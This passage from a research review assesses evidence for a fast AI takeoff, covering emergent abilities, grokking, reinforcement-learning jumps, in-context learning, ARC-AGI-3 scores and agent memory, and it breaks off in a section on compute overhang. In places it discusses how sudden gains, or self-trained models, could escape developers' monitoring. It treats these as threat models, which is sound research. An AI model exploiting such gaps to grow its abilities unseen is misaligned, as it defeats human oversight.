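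The team also traced the jump to changes in 16 attention heads, the Transformer components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. When the researchers took these heads' attention patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on a copy of the model from just before it, that copy gained most of the skill. This is good evidence that some abrupt gains are real changes in the network, though the skill tested here was predicting one token correctly in one prompt.

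### How far ahead researchers can predict a new skill

If no existing model has a skill, researchers have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning made the skill appear in weaker models, especially when they used more examples. They measured how capable a model had to be to show the skill as they reduced the number of examples, then extended that curve down to the handful that fit in a prompt to predict when the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

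They fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The table gives the largest lead at which the predictions succeeded, as a ratio of training compute. The times assume first that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier conversion, and then that progress runs ten times faster.

| Skill | Lead in compute | Warning at today's pace | Warning at ten times the pace |
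|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 4 months | 12 days |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 3 months | 9 days |

For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's success in predicting skills that small models already had, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. At today's pace, compute grows that much in about two years and nine months. People therefore get far less notice of a new skill than of an existing one, and the notice shrinks further in the scenario where they would need it most. Their method also requires someone to suspect a particular skill and have examples of it, so it can't be used to predict a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

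More recent methods look for progress that doesn't show up in test scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. Using early copies from a training run, the method predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute, equal to 14 months at today's pace, with about half the error of existing methods. But those methods are weak baselines. The paper cites Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably.

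Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside the network instead. In 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds, a simple attention pattern formed before the ability to copy repeated sequences. The pattern's appearance predicted when the ability would arrive, typically about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about a twentieth as much warning. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and ten with a different artificial language. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

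Fifteen per cent of a nine-month run would be about six weeks, which is enough time to pause and run tests. But Howe knew which internal pattern to watch because earlier researchers had worked out how this skill operates. In an artificial language designed to make the pattern useful for something else, the warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could never learn the skill. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. Nobody knows of a comparable precursor for the ability to do original research.

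### Skills that appear under reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, gains may be abrupt because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Once the model begins to succeed occasionally, each success makes the next one more likely.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such a jump deliberately. They adapted a puzzle game into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled. When they switched back to rewarding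 only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

This jump was sudden, with no sign of it in the 128 failed attempts per problem beforehand. It was also narrow. In separate tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills they had practised separately, but they did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

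Research combines many skills, so it matters for the takeoff claim whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model already has. Experiments have given conflicting results. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model first learned the separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It solved 37 per cent of the hardest test problems, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had learned from worked examples of the combined task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model could do each part of the chained problems, but reinforcement learning did not improve its results on them until the researchers included some two-part examples in its earlier training.

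Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Improvement depends both on having the component skills and on whether the model ever produces a complete solution by chance during training. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could do every component reliably still failed to improve because they never happened to put the components together. A modest number of combined examples was enough for them to improve.

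This account, combined with the all-or-nothing arithmetic, is probably the best case for sudden emergence. If a task has ten parts and training makes 768 attempts per step, as in the puzzle experiment, a model that gets each part right 30 per cent of the time finds a complete solution about once every 220 steps. At 50 per cent, it finds one in most steps. A moderate improvement in the base model therefore makes rewards about 165 times as frequent, which could be the difference between no learning and rapid mastery. An evaluator who knew what the parts were could still detect the improvement by testing them separately.

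### From one test to general ability

GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and proposed a change. But Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, beat chance without that change, so experts had failed to predict this emergent skill.

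The increase in compute is 8.3-fold, which takes about 10 months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Counting only training compute, which grows fourfold a year, it takes about 18 months. The interval between GPT-3 and PaLM was just under two years. If progress were ten times faster than the twelvefold rate, the same increase would take a month. The rise in performance could be steeper than this, since there is no model between the two sizes to locate where it began. However, those 10 months only take a model from guessing to doing better than guessing on one test of word meanings.

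General ability has risen much more slowly. In the comparison of 809 models on MMLU-Pro described earlier, going from 10 to 90 per cent correct required about 365,000 times as much compute. One explanation is that a broad test combines many skills with different thresholds, so the average score rises gradually even if each skill appears abruptly. For a broad skill to appear suddenly, many thresholds would have to coincide, or the other components would all have to depend on a single missing one.

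The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found is limited evidence that thresholds can coincide, because their four benchmarks were two kinds of test, each in two languages. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is a better example of a broad gain that trend forecasts missed. But that gain came from a new training method and appeared as faster progress over the following year, so it doesn't show that a slightly larger model can suddenly acquire a general skill.

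### Grade and missing step

The grade for sudden gains in individual skills is *narrow demonstration in a full-size system*. GPT-3 and PaLM were among the largest models of their time. Harsh scoring explains most of the reported jumps, but the experiments on loss thresholds, random seeds and attention patterns show that it doesn't explain all of them. The takeoff claim, in which a slightly larger model gains a dangerous general skill without warning, is still graded *argument only*.

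The missing step is a broad skill that goes from near zero to expert level with one release's increase in compute, after careful tests of the previous model showed no sign of it. Those tests would have to include partial credit, many attempts at each problem, fine-tuning, and tasks long enough for the model to correct its own mistakes. Failing an all-or-nothing test wouldn't be enough, because a model can score zero on one while getting half of every answer right.

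## Grokking: delayed and sudden generalisation

Unlike emergent abilities, grokking happens within a single training run, with the model's size and training data fixed. People who expect an abrupt takeoff sometimes cite it as evidence that a model can train for a long time without visibly getting better at generalising, then improve a lot with a little more training. If general ability worked this way, a model that looked stuck could become far more capable within days, and its developer would have had little reason to expect it.

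### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 plus 10 is 3. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it could learn how they were related only from the equations it saw. In the best-known run, the researchers trained a network on half of all possible division equations and tested it on the other half.

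The network got almost every training equation right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it was still doing little better than chance on the equations it hadn't seen. It got nearly all of those right only after close to a million steps.

The published graph has a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise look more sudden than it was. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would take up about the first tenth of the run, and the climb would take up much of the rest.

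The delay also depended on training data being scarce. On a related task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together.

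### What changes during the flat stretch

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside a network before its test score improved. They trained a one-layer Transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the training pairs, but it couldn't add unseen pairs until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

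The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so turning through the angle for *a* and then the angle for *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. It then scores every possible answer *c*, roughly as follows:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of *k*, which in this network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each value sets a different frequency, or speed of rotation. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the network's output raised its loss significantly, while deleting everything except these frequencies lowered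 its loss by 70 per cent.

Once they knew the final method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They used two hidden progress measures, which track a skill inside the network before it affects the test score. *Restricted loss* measures how well the network does using only the five key frequencies. *Excluded loss* measures how well it does on the training pairs without them. They found three phases:

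| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Performance on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network stores the training pairs and makes no use of the key frequencies. | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method grows and gradually takes over the training pairs. | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade. | Improves suddenly |

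During circuit formation, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which showed that the network was making steady progress even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.

Cleanup took up a third of the first 14,000 epochs. In a nine-month training run with the same proportions, cleanup would last three months, and the hidden measures would already have been changing for five months when it began. The developer would have time to react, but only if they knew what to measure.

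The developer would have had a problem here, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the key frequencies. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, says researchers typically analyse a completed mechanism and then apply the resulting measure to earlier copies of the model. Howe's forecasts of copying ability also relied on an earlier analysis of this kind.

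### Why the general method wins

Once a network gets every training example right, it might seem to have no reason to change. But training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α / 2) × (size of the weights)²

The constant α sets how strong the penalty is. The network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident in its correct answers, but this usually requires larger weights. The penalty therefore favours whichever method produces the most confidence for a given size of weights.

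Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this is why the general method replaces the memorised one. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one method. A circuit that memorises must store something extra for each new example, while one that adds by rotation can handle new examples without storing more. Above some critical amount of training data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is also slower to learn, because the network then memorises first and switches later. The test score changes abruptly because it is very sensitive to the relative strength of the two circuits.

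The theory made four predictions, which they tested mainly on addition modulo 113:

- **Cost.** Networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general method did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that had generalised perfectly went back to memorising when it continued training on a small enough subset of the data. Its accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly zero, with a sharp transition around the critical size.
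- **Weight decay.** Accuracy after ungrokking did not depend on the strength of the penalty, which affects both circuits alike.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, where the two circuits cost about the same, at least 6 of 200 networks improved late in training but ended with middling accuracy, such as 83 per cent.

These results are impressive, since nobody had reported ungrokking or semi-grokking before. But the explanation is incomplete, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, also tends towards efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does.

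Grokking may also have several causes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives it without weight decay in a simple mathematical model and warns that similar learning curves can have different explanations. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The delay therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup, so it is weak evidence that learning in general happens in sudden jumps.

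### Whether large models grok during pretraining

Developers train leading models on most of their pretraining data only once or a few times. On a single pass, the loss on each new batch measures how well the model predicts unseen text, so the model can't have a perfect training score and a terrible test score the way the arithmetic networks did.

Large models also contain many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and facts, that contribute to the same prediction. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, but their explanation of the sharp jump requires an efficient circuit that is learned slowly and an inefficient one that is learned quickly, with nothing in between.

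Cost is another obstacle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied took about seven times as long to generalise as to memorise, and the one in the original experiment took at least 100 times as long to begin generalising as to memorise. If a company spent nine months fitting its training data, equivalent delays would last more than five years in the first case and at least 75 years in the second. The company would need a strong reason to keep paying for a run that showed no improvement.

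Skills might still grok separately. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for this in ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at even intervals during pretraining. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They found no moment at which the whole model grokked. Within the matched groups they examined, accuracy on the questions rose sharply some time after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for material memorised later.

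These rises look sharp partly because of the method. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so accuracy in each group had to rise around that point. With only ten copies, they also couldn't distinguish a sudden jump from a climb that lasted a tenth of the run. The delays are more interesting, but they don't show that the model first memorised an answer and then discovered a rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that researchers know the correct rule in modular arithmetic but not in many large-scale tasks, where it is therefore hard to tell a reusable method from a lucky correlation.

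*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) criticises the OLMoE study for fine-tuning each copy before testing it, since the fine-tuning could have caused some of the improvement. Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They compared pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose key phrase had not.

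In five of the six sets of sentences that suited the method, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps before they did so on phrases that never appear there. The sixth set showed no delay. Random divisions of the same sentences didn't produce the gap. But the unseen phrases probably also contain rarer words, so part of the delay may just reflect harder examples. Different grammatical skills also improved at different times while the overall training loss fell smoothly, which is further evidence against a single jump for the whole model.

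### Jumps during reinforcement learning

The most dramatic jump of this kind in a language model came in the puzzle-programming experiment by Sun and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters. They call it grokking, but in the strict sense of the term, a network already gets perfect results on its training data before it generalises. These models failed on their training problems too until the jump.

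For takeoff, the timing of the jump matters more than whether it is called grokking. A training run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so the plateau of about 450 steps before the jump lasted about 32 hours. A developer who tested such a model once a day could easily miss the start of the jump. However, reinforcement learning doesn't always end a plateau. On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero throughout, even when training gave partial credit.

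Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation of when these plateaus occur. They analysed a simplified Transformer that earns a reward only if its final answer to an *L*-step problem is right. The strength of the learning signal is then roughly proportional to

mᴸ(1 − m)

where *m* is the model's probability of taking the right step minus its probability of taking a typical wrong one. At *m* = 0.5, the signal from a 35-step problem is about a billion times weaker than the signal from a 5-step problem. At *m* = 0.95, it is only about five times weaker. Practice on short problems can therefore raise *m* until longer problems become learnable.

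They tested this by training language models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to multiply. When the training problems were closely spaced in difficulty, for example with every length from three to nine digits, the models learned each length shortly after the one before. When the gaps were wide, as with only three, six and nine digits, the models went through long plateaus and did not learn the hardest problems within the 1,000-step run.

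These results suggest that a company training on a broad mixture of problems should see fairly steady progress. A skill much harder than anything else in the mixture could still appear suddenly. But the experiments varied only problem length, and real research tasks differ in many other ways.

### From one task to many

A circuit that adds by rotation has few uses besides modular addition. Even within modular arithmetic, Power and colleagues found one formula on which their network never generalised, even when they trained it on up to 95 per cent of the possible equations. Sudden improvement on one task is therefore little evidence that general ability could improve suddenly.

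In a reinforcement learning study by Sun and colleagues, a sudden improvement in training carried over to some new problems but not others. The model's training success rate on bouncing-ball problems rose abruptly to 70 per cent around step 200. Afterwards, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of the problems that combined separate skills, up from almost none. But it solved fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest versions of familiar problems and almost none of those with perfectly repeating motion. All of the transfer was within one kind of programming task.

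To test for general grokking, researchers would have to follow one large model through a single training run, saving copies often enough to show how quickly it improved. They would need to choose a varied set of tasks beforehand, score them with partial credit, and report all the results, including those for tasks on which the model never improved. General grokking would appear as a steep rise in scores on many unrelated tasks within the same short interval, long after the model had memorised its training data. Researchers could then remove the part of the network that had changed. If the gains had a common cause, all the scores should fall together.

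### Grade and missing step

Grokking in the strict sense gets the grade *toy demonstration*. Researchers understand it unusually well in small networks, but the pretraining studies have found only uneven delays between skills. Abrupt gains during reinforcement learning get *narrow demonstration in a full-size system*, though only just, because the models were much smaller than frontier models. The claim that general ability could jump in this way is still supported by *argument only*.

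The missing step is for a general model to stop improving for a long time and then, with no new data or change of method, become much better at many unrelated tasks within a few days.

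## In-context learning: can a model pick up new skills without training?

In-context learning happens after release, whenever someone gives the model a prompt, whereas emergence and grokking happen during training, when the developer can save copies of the model to test. The takeoff claim is that a deployed system could master an unfamiliar field within hours by reading about it, then pass what it had learned to thousands of copies. The model's weights would stay the same, so its developer would have no training run to watch and no new version to test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) raises a related worry that a model's behaviour becomes harder to anticipate after it has read a long prompt.

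The claim combines three abilities. *Fast learning* means becoming good at something new from the material in the prompt. *Lasting learning* means keeping the gain after the session ends, in a form other copies can use. Without it, every copy starts each session from scratch. *Learning that builds on itself* means each thing learned makes the next one quicker to learn. Without this, lasting knowledge still accumulates, but the pace of learning never increases.

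### How a model learns from its prompt

The best understood mechanism is the *induction head*, an attention head that completes repeated patterns. Suppose a model reads the nonsense sequence "blick dax fep blick". It can't have memorised what comes after "blick", but it can work out a good guess in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "dax" now carries the label "follows blick", and the position of "fep" carries "follows dax".
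2. At the second "blick", the induction head searches for a position labelled "follows blick" and finds "dax".
3. The induction head copies "dax" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is a small learning procedure, not a stored fact. In larger models, the same heads also seem to match tokens that are similar but not identical, which could let them continue more abstract patterns. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had formed induction heads.

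Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed under 0.15 until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by roughly 5 billion, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same short period of training.

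For a large model, that window comes 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, or within the first week of a nine-month run. The abrupt change happens long before release, so it is no reason to expect a sudden jump in a deployed model's ability to learn.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, but a small design change that let them form these heads also gave them in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal experiment to language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using artificial token sequences.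 Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

### Learning a task or recognising one

If a prompt reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will answer "dog". The model learned French during training, so the examples only indicate which of its existing skills to use. The takeoff claim requires the model to learn something it didn't already know.

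Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* with a problem that a model could not solve by memorisation. They trained a small Transformer (9.5 million parameters) on prompts of example inputs and outputs. Each prompt used a different hidden rule, which multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 weights and added up the results. The model had to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input.

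The model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, gets the answer exactly right after 20. The model had seen 32 million rules in training, but using the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2, so it must have learned a general method for finding the weights.

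The model had also trained only on problems of this type. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many different rules a model must see before it can learn new ones. They varied the number of rules in the training data, using a similar problem with eight weights and some random noise.

A model that only recognises familiar rules would compare the examples with each rule it knows and average those rules, weighted by how well they fit:

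weight of a rule ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. A rule whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's gets about 14 per cent as much weight. This method is the best possible for familiar rules, but it does badly on a rule that resembles none of them.

With up to about 64 training rules, the Transformer behaved almost exactly like this. With more, it got better at learning new rules. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that range, further training on the same rules made the model rely more on recognising them, while above it, further training improved its performance on rules it had never seen, until it nearly matched the best general method.

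A model can learn new tasks from a prompt if its training covered enough tasks of the same type. The number of training tasks needed rose when the problem had more weights and when the model had more layers. Nobody has a comparable count for real subjects. It is unclear what would count as one "task" in virology, or whether practice in other sciences would help a model learn virology from a prompt.

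### A language learned from one book

Kalamang, a Papuan language spoken in Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so it offers a rare chance to test whether a model can learn a real subject from a document. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, which supplies a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The language models of the time managed some translation but did worse than a person who had the same materials and no prior knowledge of Kalamang.

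In February 2024, Google gave the materials to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once. The technical report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, concluded that the model learned to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Sceptics asked who could have judged the translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human learner, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) says instead that the models fell short of the human baseline.

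Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book help a model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different combinations. The scores below measure overlap with a reference translation, out of 100.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
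| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's example sentences, word list and 400 extra sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 extra sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book, but the model translated into English about as well with them alone as with the whole book. The whole book gave it a small advantage when translating from English. Aycock and colleagues could explain the differences by how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. They found no evidence that the model had used the book's explanations to translate.

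This weakens the takeoff claim, because newcomers to a field must learn much of it from explanations. But Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and a later experiment had a more favourable result. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of artificial languages, gave GPT-5 the complete grammar, and counted only exact matches as correct translations. With small grammars and short sentences, GPT-5 was nearly perfect, so it could follow rules it had never seen. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules needed for a human language, and also fell for sentences longer than about 20 words. Its typical errors were choosing the wrong word or inventing one.

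Exact scoring makes this decline look steeper than the underlying change, for the same reason it exaggerates emergent abilities. But a researcher learning a new field also has to apply many rules at once without a serious mistake.

### Unfamiliar games

The most impressive recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions and no stated goal. Players have to find out what each action does, work out how to win, and use what they have learned on harder levels. People can solve all the games.

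The score depends on how few actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 1 per cent. Such low scores can make a model look less capable than it is, but the early models had problems besides inefficiency. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models score 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but still misunderstood how the game worked.

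Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard test software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. With those features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. By November, ARC Prize had reported scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

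Much of this ability was already present in earlier models, even though the gain looks sudden and broad, as the emergence claim requires. The software around a model, often called a *harness*, controls what the model sees and remembers between actions. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material.

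Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and run it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent this way, with no change to its weights. This score somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the team used the public games, which are easier, and reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Even so, careful testing would have found most of this ability before GPT-6 arrived.

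The games are good evidence of fast learning, because the players had to discover the rules. But as ARC Prize points out, they are also small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. The models may have practised many similar games during training, in which case we would expect them to succeed on new ones, based on the result of Raventós and colleagues. We could not infer from that how they would do in a field where experiments are slow, results are noisy and nobody knows whether a solution exists.

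### Making the learning last

What a model learns from a prompt disappears after the session unless something stores it. The simplest way to store it is as text. An agent can keep notes, or save instructions and programs in a *skill library* and load the relevant ones for later tasks. Any copy of the agent that can read these files can use them too.

But notes can leave out much of what a model has worked out. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see.

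| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra's notes were unusually good, with a compact shorthand it invented for objects, rules and plans, but at every setting it still did much worse with the notes alone. A fresh copy given only the notes would probably have the same difficulty. A company could also copy the preserved reasoning, but only to systems able to use it, and outside evaluators would have less to inspect.

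Notes can also get worse over time. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that useful memories become faulty when language models keep updating them, and by Dong and colleagues, who studied failures caused by agents' saved skills. Even rare errors could accumulate. If each rewrite of a file had a 99 per cent chance of preserving any given fact, only about 37 per cent of the facts would survive 100 rewrites. The actual error rate may be much lower, but an agent may also be unlikely to notice the errors.

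Saved programs have an advantage here, because an agent can test them. Schema rejects any set of rules that fails to reproduce what has already happened in the game. An agent can't run that kind of test on a note about which research directions look promising, so skill libraries should work best in fields where a computer can verify the results.

In-context learning is also limited by the length of the prompt. The Kalamang grammar, at about 100,000 words, fits in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which can hold a million tokens, but the literature of a scientific field is far too long. An agent must therefore search that literature for the relevant parts, and it may not detect what it has missed. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares several solutions, including keeping the full history, having the model maintain a notepad, and using a separate memory system that retrieves the ten most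 relevant entries at each step.

The alternative is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works. Its oldest known problem is catastrophic interference, where training on new material damages what a network learned before. Researchers have used the Kalamang materials to study ways around the limits of the prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) trains the content of a text into a model's weights, and *Cartridges* (2025) compresses a long document into a form that a model can load.

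Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences for one hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. But when they fine-tuned Gemini on the same sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than when it had them in its prompt. What a large model can learn from a prompt may therefore be hard to transfer to its weights, although a new learning algorithm could change this.

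The one-hour run also matters for oversight, because a system that could train small models for itself might acquire a lasting skill without the months-long run a developer would expect to monitor.

### Learning that builds on itself

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols. This resembles how human knowledge accumulates, but Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. Nobody compared it with a copy that began each level without the earlier tools, so it is unclear how much they helped.

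A proper test would give an agent a long series of unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty and let it keep its notes and programs throughout. A second copy of the agent would start each task without any notes or programs from earlier ones. If learning builds on itself, the first agent's advantage should keep growing. For example, if each task reduced the work needed for the next by 5 per cent, the fiftieth task would take only about 8 per cent as much work as the first. A single tool that halved the work needed for every later task would be valuable, but the advantage would not keep growing.

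Such growth could plausibly happen without any change to the weights, since people have built up science for millennia with much the same brains, by writing down what they learned and inventing better tools. The main reason for doubt is that human science relies on many people to check and correct the record, while agents currently tend to damage their own notes. An agent with fixed weights may also reach a point where more notes no longer help, because it can't combine them any better than before. Some agents can rewrite their own code, which might remove part of this limit by letting them change how they search and use their notes.

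### Grades and missing steps

Fast learning gets a high grade because several leading general models have mastered games whose rules they had to discover. Lasting learning gets a lower grade because the successes involve a single game or a single language. The maze programs are suggestive evidence of learning that builds on itself, but they don't demonstrate it without a comparison.

| Ability | Grade | Missing step |
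|---|---|---|
| Fast learning | *Frontier demonstration in leading general models* | A model reads the literature of an unfamiliar field and, within hours, solves research problems there as well as an expert. |
| Lasting learning | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | An agent learns on the job for months without its memory deteriorating, and fresh copies match it once they have that memory. |
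| Learning that builds on itself | *Argument only* | An agent with fixed weights learns each new field faster than the last, and its lead over a copy without its notes keeps growing. |

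## Compute overhang: how much could a new method put to use at once?

With a better harness, GPT-5.6 Sol mastered most of the public ARC-AGI-3 games without new chips or training. A gain like that is available as soon as somebody finds the method, whereas a large data centre takes a year or more to build. Fast-takeoff scenarios therefore often include a compute overhang.

People use the word for three different claims:

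- **Spare hardware.** Existing computers could do far more with a better algorithm, so whoever finds it gains years of progress at once.
- **Cheap copies.** Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the cluster that trained it can run a huge number of copies.
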